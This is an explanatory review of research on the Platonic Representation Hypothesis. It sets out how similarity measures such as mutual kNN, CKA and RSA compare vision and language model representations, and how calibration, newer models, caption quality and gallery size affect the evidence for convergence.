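# Where AI models' internal representations stop converging: missing information, fine detail and training objectives

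## What is said to converge, and how is it measured?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the conjecture that as neural networks grow larger and more capable, they come to arrange the things they represent in the same way, even when one network has learned only from pictures and another only from text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues named the idea and ran its best-known experiment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Phillip Isola, the senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the field finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. Much of the disagreement is about measurement, specifically what it means for two networks to arrange things "in the same way" and how much of that anyone has observed.

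### From an input to a vector

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. An image model starts from pixel values, and a language model starts from tokens, the short pieces into which software splits text. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's output. The list a model computes for an input at a given layer is its representation of that input. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each artificial neuron in the layer. Modern models have thousands of neurons per layer.

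A single model usually represents related inputs as vectors that point in similar directions. In Quanta Magazine's example, a language model's vector for "dog" is close to its vectors for "pet" and "furry" and far from its vector for "molasses". The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

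Comparing vectors from two different models is harder because their numbers can't be matched by position. Neuron 17 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another, since training starts from random values and which neuron ends up responding to what depends largely on chance. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

Two models can represent the same relationship with different coordinates. Suppose one model represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents the cat as (0, 1) and the dog as (−0.6, 0.8). No coordinate matches, but the two pairs of vectors differ only by a 90-degree rotation, and the cosine between cat and dog is 0.8 in both models.

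Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier when testing computational models against brain recordings. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe how hard it is to decide which unit of a model corresponds to which recording channel.

A similarity score is too lenient if it ignores every difference that an invertible linear map (a reversible matrix that turns one model's vectors into the other's) can remove. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a score cannot distinguish two representations once each has as many independent dimensions as there are test examples. They argued that a score should ignore only rotations, reorderings of neurons and overall changes of scale.

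Their solution was to stop comparing vectors across models. Instead, one measures how similar every pair of examples is within the first model, does the same within the second, and then compares the two tables. The cognitive scientist's phrase for this, which Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University used to Quanta Magazine, is "the similarity of similarities". Huh and colleagues adopt the same approach. If $f(x_i)$ is a model's vector for item $i$, its similarity structure, or kernel, is the table

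$$K(i,j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up. For vectors of length 1, this is the cosine. Alignment, in this literature, is the degree to which two such tables agree. The word has nothing to do with human values here.

The approach also works for models that cannot take the same input. For example, researchers can give photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. With $n$ captioned photographs, each model yields an $n \times n$ table, and row 12 in both tables corresponds to the same photograph. The comparison therefore depends on how well the captions match the photographs.

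### The hypothesis

Huh and colleagues write that networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" are "converging to a shared ...". A modality is a kind of data, such as images, text or sound.

Huh and colleagues treat images (X) and text (Y) as two projections of the same world (Z). Cameras produce the images, and people produce the text by describing what is there. A model trained on X and a model trained on Y never observe Z directly, but the regularities in both kinds of data come from Z, so both models should end up representing those regularities. The name "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on a wall. Huh and colleagues use "statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events in the world that produce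 the data, which describes what tends to occur together.

This claim is stronger than saying that good models resemble one another. Two image models might have similar representations because both learned the quirks of the same set of photographs. Similarity between an image model and a language model is harder to explain that way, which is why the argument for convergence relies so heavily on image-text comparisons.

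Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that would drive convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations can serve a large number of tasks than a small number, so models that must do more have fewer possible solutions left.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, bigger models are more likely to be able to express something close to it, whatever their architecture.
- **Simplicity.** Deep networks tend towards simple fits to their data, and if that tendency strengthens with size, it narrows the range of solutions that large models reach.

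Each of these three reasons to expect convergence depends on a condition. The capacity argument, for instance, holds only if different training objectives have similar optima. Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every observation preserves all the information about the event that produced it.

### Three ways to compare two tables

Dozens of measures reduce two similarity tables to a single number. Three recur in the debate, and they respond to different things, so it helps to compute all three on one small example.

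In this example with invented numbers, an image model and a language model give the following cosines for four captioned photographs of a car, a van, a bus and a road.

| Pair | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| car, van | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| van, bus | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| car, bus | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| car, road | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| bus, road | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| van, road | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The models differ in many details, but mainly in how they represent the car. A car looks like a bus, but captions about cars have more to do with roads.

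**Mutual kNN** (mutual k-nearest neighbours) is the average share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Write $N_k^A(i)$ for the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ for those in model B. Then

$$\text{mutual kNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 2$, the car's neighbours are van and bus in the image model, and van and road in the language model. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the car scores 1/2. The van, the bus and the road have the same two neighbours in both models and score 1 each. The average is 7/8.

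The score depends on $k$, which the researcher chooses. The same two models score 7/8 at $k = 2$ but 1 at $k = 1$, because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both. They also score 1 at $k = 3$, because each item has only three others in the set and all of them count as neighbours. Because the set is so small, even two unrelated models would average 2/3 at $k = 2$ by chance.

Mutual kNN depends only on which items are in each neighbourhood, not on their order, their exact distances or anything farther away. As Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the fineness of the comparison depends on the size of the gallery, the set of $n$ items searched for neighbours. In a sparse gallery, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle. In a dense one, an image model may return a car in the same pose while a language model returns a caption about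 the same make of car.

**CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares the whole tables at once. One first centres each table, subtracting row and column averages so that every row and column sums to zero. Writing $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the centred tables,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is also a cosine, but between two similarity tables, each treated as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. The toy tables, with a 1 for each item's similarity to itself, give about 0.91.

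CKA responds most to the largest contrasts in the data. Kornblith and colleagues show this by splitting each table into independent directions of variation. CKA weights the agreement between a direction in one model and a direction in the other in proportion to how much variation each accounts for. If the biggest contrast in a set of photographs is between animals and vehicles, two models that share it can score well while differing over breeds of dog. Kornblith and colleagues also trained a pair of networks on a dataset with ten classes of object, and the part the two shared near the output had roughly ten dimensions, about one per class.

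CKA's popularity is justified, though. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different random starting points and tested whether each similarity measure could match a layer in one network with the same layer in another. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best of the older canonical correlation methods, most of which discard information about scale.

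**RSA** (representational similarity analysis) comes from the neuroscience work of Kriegeskorte and colleagues. It describes each model by its list of distances between all pairs of items, which, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, put it, captures the distinctions that a representation emphasises or plays down. In the version that Koepke and colleagues use, the distance is one minus the cosine, and the score is a rank correlation:

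$$\text{RSA} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(d^A_{ij},\, d^B_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

A rank correlation replaces each distance with its rank, from smallest to largest. In the toy set, the six pairs have the same order in both models, except that car–bus and car–road swap third and fourth place. The rank correlation is therefore $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$.

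RSA compares how two models order the distances between all pairs of items. It is stricter than CKA in that two models can share the large contrasts and still score lower because they order thousands of smaller distances differently. Most of the score also comes from pairs of largely unrelated items, since a set of 1,024 items has 523,776 pairs and few of them are close neighbours.

The toy results of 0.875, 0.91 and 0.94 do not form a ranking, because their scales differ and so do the scores that unrelated models would get by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for chance scores by shuffling the pairing of items.

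### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other, using 1,000 photographs of places. The models that did well on more of a standard set of visual tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker models were.

They then turned to images and text, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Quanta Magazine counted five vision models and 11 language models in the experiment. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, in various sizes. Some of the vision models had learned by naming the object in a picture, and others had learned by filling in hidden patches or from unlabeled images. The CLIP models had learned by matching pictures to captions.

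Huh and colleagues fed each image to the vision models and each caption to the language models. A language model produces a vector for every token, so they averaged these into one vector per caption at each layer. Using only the last token's vector gave no strong sign of agreement. They scaled all vectors to the same length, trimmed extreme values and computed mutual kNN with $k = 10$. Nobody knew in advance which layers should correspond, so they tried every pairing of layers and kept the highest score. This is common practice, but taking the maximum over many pairings raises the score even when the representations have no real similarity.

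The language models were ranked by how well they predicted ordinary web text. Better predictors agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP scored highest, as expected, because it had already learned from captions. Its score fell after further training to classify images.

The highest agreement was about 0.16. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but far below 1, which would mean complete agreement. Of the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model, between one and two on average also had captions among the ten closest to that image's caption in the language model.

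The choice of measure affected the result. Huh and colleagues report that they first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The upward trend became clearer when they restricted a CKA-like score to nearest neighbours and made the neighbourhoods smaller. Their argument for a local measure is reasonable, but they settled on it after another measure had failed to show much, and the trend they reported is specifically in shared neighbours.

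"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" leaves open whether a score of 0.16 shows strong alignment, with the rest of the gap being "noise", or poor alignment with "major differences left to explain". To judge that, one would at least need to know what two good vision models score against each other under the same conditions, because even they will not reach 1.

Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four members of the original team and co-authored *Back into Plato's Cave*, finds the differences between models more interesting than the similarities. He also pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most data. Isola answers that science looks for universals, and that cataloguing disagreements explains less than finding what models have in common.

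### Existence, growth and identity

People who cite the hypothesis tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The most modest of the three claims is that some agreement exists between models trained separately on different modalities. A score reliably above chance is enough to establish this, and it is the least disputed claim. Even Koepke and colleagues, who sharply criticize the hypothesis, accept that image and text models divide the world into the same broad categories.

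To support the claim that agreement grows as models improve, the score must not rise merely because larger models have wider layers or more of them, and the trend should continue in models newer than those that first suggested it. Both points are in dispute. Gröger and colleagues find that growth on whole-table measures such as CKA largely disappears after correction for chance, while agreement about neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues report that agreement levels off for recent language models when they rank those models by reasoning and knowledge tests.

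The claim that *agreement ends in identity* is about a limit at which the two similarity tables would match entirely, up to overall scale, and all three measures would equal 1. A rising curve can't show this by itself, since a score that has climbed to 0.16 might flatten out at 0.3. The case for identity therefore has to come from theory. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument strictly holds only where each kind of observation preserves everything about the world behind it, and they grant that two models with fundamentally different information "cannot converge to the same representation".

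## Is the measured agreement real, and does it still grow as models improve?

A wide language model can get a higher similarity score against a vision model than a narrow one does, even when neither language model has anything in common with the vision model. This is a problem for the convergence hypothesis, whose main evidence is that scores rise with model size, because larger models tend to be both wider (more numbers in each vector) and deeper (more layers). Gröger and colleagues worked out how much width and depth alone add to a score, built a correction, and reran the original image-text comparison with it.

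### Scores that rise without agreement

The effect of width is easiest to see by computing CKA from neurons instead of from similarity tables, which gives the same number. For every neuron in model A and every neuron in model B, take the covariance of their activity over the $n$ items, meaning how far the two rise and fall together. Square it, and add up the squares. Two unrelated neurons have a true covariance of zero, but a finite sample almost never shows exactly zero, and squaring stops the positive and negative accidents from cancelling. If the models have $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons, there are $d_x d_y$ such accidents to add up. For unrelated models whose neurons are uncorrelated and have unit variance, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected total is

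$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}^2\Big] = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $C_{ab}$ is the covariance of neuron $a$ in one model with neuron $b$ in the other.

This total grows with the square of the width, but CKA divides it by a term that grows only in proportion to the width, so the chance score is of order $d/n$. For two unrelated models with $d$ independent neurons each, compared on $n$ items, a rough calculation gives $\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}$. That is about 0.09 when there are ten times as many items as neurons and 0.5 when there are equally many. Neurons in real networks are correlated, so their chance scores should be lower. Still, the original experiment had only 1,024 items, and $d/n$ in the rerun ranged from 0.19 to 8.

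Width also inflates CKA when the models do share something. With the number of items fixed, the raw score approaches 1 as the vectors gain dimensions, whatever the true similarity. With enough independent dimensions, nearly all item vectors are at right angles to one another, so every model's similarity table has large numbers on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, and any two such tables match. Among pairs of pretrained vision models from two families, all given the same 1,024 images, the score that chance alone could produce also rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

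Mutual kNN behaves differently. If two models are unrelated, an item's $k$ neighbours in one are a random draw from the $n-1$ other items as far as the other is concerned, so the expected share in common is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, the chance score is 0.0098. It doesn't depend on the models' width, and the researcher can hold $k$ and $n$ fixed across every comparison. RSA also has a chance score near zero at any width. Procrustes distance, which rotates one model's vectors as closely as possible onto the other's and measures the remaining difference, has the same weakness as CKA.

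Depth matters because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers offer $M = L_A L_B$ chances for a lucky score. If a single chance score has mean $\mu$ and typical spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. The growth is slow but it doesn't stop. For independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 4 is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16,384 is about four. Those are the numbers of layer pairs for two-layer and 128-layer models, the extremes that Gröger and colleagues tried with layers made of pure random numbers. The deeper pairs duly got higher best scores. Adjacent layers in a real network resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of tries without removing the effect.

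### Null calibration

The correction shuffles which caption goes with which image to find the score the same two models would get if the images and captions were unrelated. It uses no theory about any particular measure.

1. Shuffle the captions, so that each photograph has a random partner. Each model's own similarity table keeps all its internal structure, and only the correspondence between the two tables is lost.
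2. Compute the score again. Repeat this for $K$ different shuffles, typically 200 to 500.
3. Put the $K$ chance scores and the real score in one sorted list and read off the value at the 95th percentile. This is the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles it is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at its maximum:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

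Here $s_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible one, usually 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small language model gets a CKA of 0.60 against a vision model and a large one gets 0.70. If shuffling gives thresholds of 0.50 and 0.625, both models have a calibrated score of 0.20, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from width.

When the reported number is the best over many layer pairs, the shuffled data has to go through the same selection. Each chance score is the maximum over all layer pairs after applying a single shuffle to every layer of one model. Correcting each layer pair separately and then picking the best still inflates the score, as Gröger and colleagues found when they tried it on their random layers.

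The procedure guarantees that unrelated models get a calibrated score above zero at most 5% of the time, provided the items are interchangeable. If a dataset has clusters, such as several photographs from one encyclopaedia article, the shuffling has to account for them. A score of zero means no relationship between the two models, and models trained on pictures and descriptions of the same world should easily exceed it.

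### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. Every pair agreed more than expected by chance on both CKA and mutual kNN, and most reached the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles can give, about 0.002. So the agreement is real and isn't an artefact of the models' width or depth.

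Calibration weakens the link between agreement and model quality for some measures but barely changes it for others. Language models were ranked by how well they predict ordinary text, and this ranking was correlated with each measure's agreement score. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which was computed on a smaller set of 48 pairs because it requires more computation. It went from 0.85 to 0.84 for mutual kNN and also changed little for two other neighbour-based measures. For a variant of CKA that already has an analytical correction for small samples, it dropped from 0.65 to −0.01. Since that variant accounts for width, its raw trend presumably came mostly from picking the best layers.

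Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA does not increase systematically with model size. A correlation of 0.45 suggests some increase, although it comes from few language models and the 204 pairs are far from independent. More importantly, Huh and colleagues based their case on mutual kNN, not on CKA, which had given them only a weak trend. (A correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a weak trend, because it measures how consistently a score rises, not how steeply.) Calibration therefore most weakens claims of growing agreement that used whole-table measures, and it leaves the original mutual kNN curve intact.

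The pattern was similar for video. With 1,024 captioned clips, calibrated CKA between video and language models had no trend. Mutual kNN rose with the quality of the language model when the video model was one of the two larger ones, but changed little when the video model was small.

### Neighbours without distances

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Aristotle's *Categories*, which describes relatives as things defined by their relation to other things.

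This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, which implies it but does not follow from it. If two models had identical similarity tables, every item would have the same neighbours in both. But two models can both put dogs next to cats and vans next to lorries while placing the animals at different distances from the vehicles. Gröger and colleagues present their version as a refinement of the original and leave open why models would share neighbourhoods without sharing the larger layout.

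They also argue that the models agree on which items are close, but not on how close they are. To test this, they used a form of CKA that replaces each similarity with $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\sigma^2)$, so only very near items count when $\sigma$ is small. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the raw scores were close to 1 but the calibrated scores were close to 0, and for most model pairs the agreement was indistinguishable from chance. Agreement reappeared at larger $\sigma$, but it levelled off as the language models improved.

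The result at $\sigma = 0.1$ is weaker evidence than it looks. For vectors of length 1, two items with a cosine of 0.8 get a value of $e^{-20}$, about two billionths. According to Koepke and colleagues, 0.8 is the average cosine between one of these photographs and its nearest neighbour in a standard vision model. A table in which even nearest neighbours typically have values that small contains almost no information about distances, so it's no surprise that two such tables don't agree beyond chance. The models may well disagree about local distances, but this test can't establish that.

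A more general problem with contrasting local and global measures is that they differ in what they compare as well as in scale, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out. Mutual kNN is local and depends only on the order of distances, while CKA is global and depends on their sizes. When one trend survives and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

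RSA helps to separate them because it covers all pairs of items but uses only the order of their distances. Koepke and colleagues calibrated it with the same shuffling procedure and related it to language-model quality in 19 older models. How well a model predicts Wikipedia text accounted for 69% of the variation in RSA, against 32% for calibrated CKA and 73% for mutual kNN. So RSA, though a global measure, behaves much more like the neighbour measure than like CKA. This suggests that agreement in those older models grew in the ordering of distances, at long range as well as short, and that "local" may be the wrong word for the agreement that survives. Koepke and colleagues object to the word for a different reason, that ten neighbours among 1,024 items is itself a coarse test.

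### Do newer language models stay on the line?

The language models in the 204 pairs come from the same families as in the original experiment, which are old by the field's standards. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend extends to newer models. They used 55 language models: 19 older ones from Huh and colleagues' work and 36 recent ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS. Measuring a representation requires access to a model's internals, so this test and all similar ones exclude the strongest proprietary systems.

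They measured agreement with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, using the original Wikipedia captions. For each of six language benchmarks they fitted a straight line to the older models, predicting agreement from benchmark score. Then they applied the same line to the recent models and computed

$$R^2_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2},$$

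where $a_i$ is a recent model's agreement with DINOv2, $\hat a_i$ is what the old line predicts for it, and $\bar a$ is the average over the recent models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the line does no better than guessing the average every time. At −1.75 the squared errors are 2.75 times as large as they would be with that guess.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mutual kNN, older models | Mutual kNN, recent models | RSA, recent models | CKA, recent models |
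|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

The earlier trend of agreement growing as models improve fails badly on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. It partly holds on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are closer to what language models are trained to do, when agreement is measured with mutual kNN. Koepke and colleagues give more weight to the reasoning tests because recent models' scores are clustering near the top of the other two.

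Many recent models have had further training to follow instructions or to imitate another model's reasoning, which could raise their arithmetic scores while pulling their representations away from vision. To check whether this explained the line's failure, Koepke and colleagues assembled 25 recent models without such training. The line failed for these too, with values from −1.34 to −5.11 on the four reasoning and knowledge tests. Even the values for HellaSwag and Wikitext turned slightly negative, so the partial success in the table depends on which models are included.

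A large negative $R^2_{\text{new}}$ doesn't by itself show a plateau, because it tests one specific line, slope and height together, and would also be negative if agreement were still rising more slowly. The formula also divides by the spread among the recent models, so if their agreement scores are similar, modest errors can produce a large negative value. Better and more direct evidence for a plateau is that models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the older set, don't agree with DINOv2 any more than it does. For RSA and CKA, curves fitted without assuming a straight line also flatten out over the range that the recent models cover.

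The vision model was always DINOv2, in four sizes. If DINOv2's similarity to any language model has a limit, a better language model can't raise the score past it. The plateau appeared at all four sizes, but nobody in this dispute has yet improved the vision and language models together.

### Cleaner captions

The captions might also be lowering the score. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captions. The Wikipedia captions are short and noisy, and many describe little of what is visible. The captions they used for CC3M, a set of web images, are short and machine-written. DOCCI contains photographs with long, detailed descriptions written by people. They took 1,024 pairs from each set and measured agreement using mutual kNN with $k = 10$, averaging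 over five random samples where the set was large enough.

| Captions | Benchmark | Correlation with agreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | MMLU | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia | MMLU | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, shortened to 10% | MMLU | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| DOCCI | MMLU | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI | ARC | 0.73 | 0.0002 |

Null calibration left both full-length DOCCI correlations unchanged. To separate the effect of caption length from that of quality, Herbst and colleagues had a language model cut each description to about a tenth of its length, keeping only the main content. Most of the correlation remained. They conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative for the trend to appear, but don't need to be long.

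GSM8K scores did not correlate significantly with agreement with vision models, even on DOCCI. Their explanation is that MMLU and ARC draw on knowledge about the world, some of which a vision model could also learn, while school arithmetic draws on very little of it. This seems sensible, though it is an interpretation after the fact. It also narrows the claim, since agreement with vision goes with one kind of competence in language models rather than with their general capability.

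The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither group finds a useful relationship with arithmetic. Herbst and colleagues describe their correlation on the Wikipedia captions as weak to moderate and consistent with what Koepke and colleagues saw.

They also ran different tests. A correlation over 21 models, from the old BLOOMZ family to Qwen3 and DeepSeek, will be positive even if agreement rose for a while and then stopped. In that case, a trend line fitted to older models would also fail to predict newer ones. So agreement could correlate with capability over the whole range even if it has stopped rising among the newest models.

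Herbst and colleagues have the stronger argument on captions, and some of the support for it comes from Koepke and colleagues, on the other side of the debate. Koepke and colleagues criticise the calibration study for using terse Wikipedia captions, which limit how much agreement can be measured, but their own trend check uses the same captions. They also report that two language models from different families agree less with each other on these captions (an RSA of 0.75) than on richer ones written by a language model (0.92 or more). A better model may have nothing more to find in captions that contain so little information.

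But the caption explanation isn't proven. With 21 models, the rough 95% intervals for the correlation with MMLU overlap, running from about 0.3 to 0.85 for DOCCI and from just above 0 to about 0.75 for Wikipedia. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when many belong to the same few families. The obvious experiment would be to fit the line to older models on DOCCI captions and see whether newer ones follow it, but neither group reports doing this. There is decent evidence that better-informed language models agree more with vision models when the captions are good, but no clear evidence either way on whether agreement is still growing among the best models.

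### Where the agreement sits

Reporting only the best layer pair inflates the score and hides where in the two networks the agreement occurs. Herbst and colleagues therefore mapped the score for every pair of layers. On the Wikipedia set, DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B agree mainly in their later layers, with a peak score of 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the highest score, and sometimes they scored far below it. A plausible reason is that a language model's last layers specialise in choosing the next word, which a vision model doesn't do, but the maps alone can't confirm that.

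The maps look different when both models handle the same type of data. Pairs of vision models have three broad blocks of matching layers with scores above 0.3. A text-generating model and an embedding model (one trained to give similar texts similar vectors) match across many early and middle layers, while two text-generating models often match most closely in later ones.

The agreement also fits into a small part of each representation. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a model's vectors vary most, so one can discard the rest and measure agreement again. On the Wikipedia set, keeping the directions that account for 40% of the variation left agreement with DINOv2 the same or slightly better for most language models. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models. Keeping far fewer made the agreement collapse, so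 it depends on more than a handful of broad contrasts. On DOCCI, 100 dimensions of the language representation also preserved most of the agreement, although this required a larger share of the total variation.

Herbst and colleagues suggest that the discarded directions mainly hold noise or information specific to one modality. That may be right, but a hundred dimensions can preserve much of the neighbourhood structure of only 1,024 items. To show that the shared part is unusually compact, we would want to know how many dimensions it takes to preserve the agreement between two vision models.

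### Reading a score of 0.3

Null calibration fixes only the bottom of the scale, so it can't show whether the original top score of 0.16 is high or low. Herbst and colleagues add higher reference points, all measured by mutual kNN with ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

They use untrained networks with random weights as the floor. This floor differs slightly from shuffled captions, because an untrained network still processes the right input and could in principle respond to something crude in it, such as the brightness of a photograph or the length of a caption.

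Separately trained vision and language models come next. The best pairs, which combine DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a text embedding model, score above 0.3 on both DOCCI and COCO, a set of everyday photographs with short human-written captions. They score higher than the caption-trained CLIP (0.317 on COCO and 0.292 on DOCCI) and SigLIP 2, a later model of the same kind (0.285 on COCO and 0.258 on DOCCI).

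Models with no training in common can outscore models trained specifically to connect images with text. This is less surprising given that mutual kNN measures whether images have the same neighbours among themselves as their captions have. CLIP's training doesn't directly reward that; it rewards placing an image closer to its own caption than to other captions. CLIP and SigLIP 2 can also process only 77 and 64 tokens at once, so the researchers had to split long DOCCI descriptions and average over the pieces, though the ranking stayed the same with shortened captions.

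The advantage also doesn't hold for every pair or dataset. On the Wikipedia captions, CLIP scores 0.199, while DINOv3 with Qwen3-8B scores 0.143. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer and much stronger model for matching images with text, beats the separately trained pairs, scoring 0.407 on COCO and 0.445 on DOCCI. CLIP's scores are therefore a poor estimate of the highest agreement one could expect.

Two models of the same modality score about 0.5. On the Wikipedia images, the peak score between vision models is 0.538, nearly four times the cross-modal peak. With good captions, the cross-modal score is closer to three-fifths of the same-modality score. The same-modality score also depends on how closely related the two models are, so it isn't a fixed ceiling. Koepke and colleagues scored pairs of vision models on 1,000 photographs, each of a different kind of object, and got results from 0.48 to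 0.68. Small models and pairs from different families were at the low end.

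## Does the agreement hold for fine distinctions as well as broad categories?

Nearly all the mutual kNN scores so far compare each item's ten nearest neighbours in a gallery of about a thousand items, which is roughly the nearest 1%. Two models can score well if they roughly agree about which items belong together, even if they disagree about which of two similar photographs is closer to a third. With ten neighbours in a gallery of 15 million, they have to agree on the nearest 0.00007%.

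### Why gallery size sets the grain

One caption in the Wikipedia set is "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" (Schiermonnikoog is a Dutch island). Koepke and colleagues list the captions that the language model OpenLLaMA places closest to it. Among 1,024 captions, the ten nearest include a street in Vienna, a farmhouse and a brewpub, because the set has no better matches. Among a million captions, the ten nearest include a beach and a map from the same island, and lighthouses on other islands.

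The image and language models both find better neighbours in a denser gallery, but not necessarily the same ones. For example, one item is a photograph of the back of a 2004 Volvo S80. In the small gallery, the closest caption is about a Holden station wagon. In galleries of 500,000 and a million, it is about the same model of Volvo, photographed from the front. A language model treats the captions for the front and rear views as almost identical, since they differ by little more than the word "front" or "rear". An image model is more likely to pick a car photographed from a similar angle, whatever its make. Both choices are sensible, but mutual kNN counts them as a disagreement.

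Comparisons become finer as the gallery grows, but by less than the percentages suggest. Koepke and colleagues report that the average cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rises from 0.80 with 1,024 items to 0.91 with a million. For OpenLLaMA, it rises from 0.50 to 0.76. Making the gallery about a thousand times larger therefore only roughly halves the average distance (one minus the cosine) to the nearest neighbour. If two models stop agreeing at this size, they disagree about items that are still some way apart, not only about near-copies.

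### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries but enlarged the gallery, the set from which each query's neighbours are drawn. One enlarged gallery had a million Wikipedia pairs, and another had 15 million pairs from LAION-400M, a collection of images and accompanying text from the web. They compared a mid-sized DINOv2 with the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, using the pair of layers that had agreed best on the small gallery.

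Copies of the same picture would inflate the score, because both models would match them to each other. Koepke and colleagues therefore computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and kept only one of any two images whose fingerprints differed by at most two bits. They also removed repeated captions, such as "Coat of arms", which appeared 2,716 times in the Wikipedia data.

| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
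|---|---|---|
| Agreement at k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Shared neighbours, out of 10,240 | about 1,380 | about 80 |
| Chance score at k = 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0000007 |
| Agreement at k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Images with the same nearest neighbour, out of 1,024 | about 59 | about 1 |

The counts in the table are the scores multiplied by the number of queries. At the finest setting, the two models had the same nearest neighbour for about one image in the whole set.

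The 15-million-item gallery differs from the small one in source as well as size, because its text comes from the web rather than Wikipedia captions. But agreement fell steeply even in the million-item Wikipedia gallery, where the source stayed the same. Agreement also fell when larger models were compared, including the largest DINOv2 paired with the 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. Longer captions raised the scores, but agreement still fell as the gallery grew.

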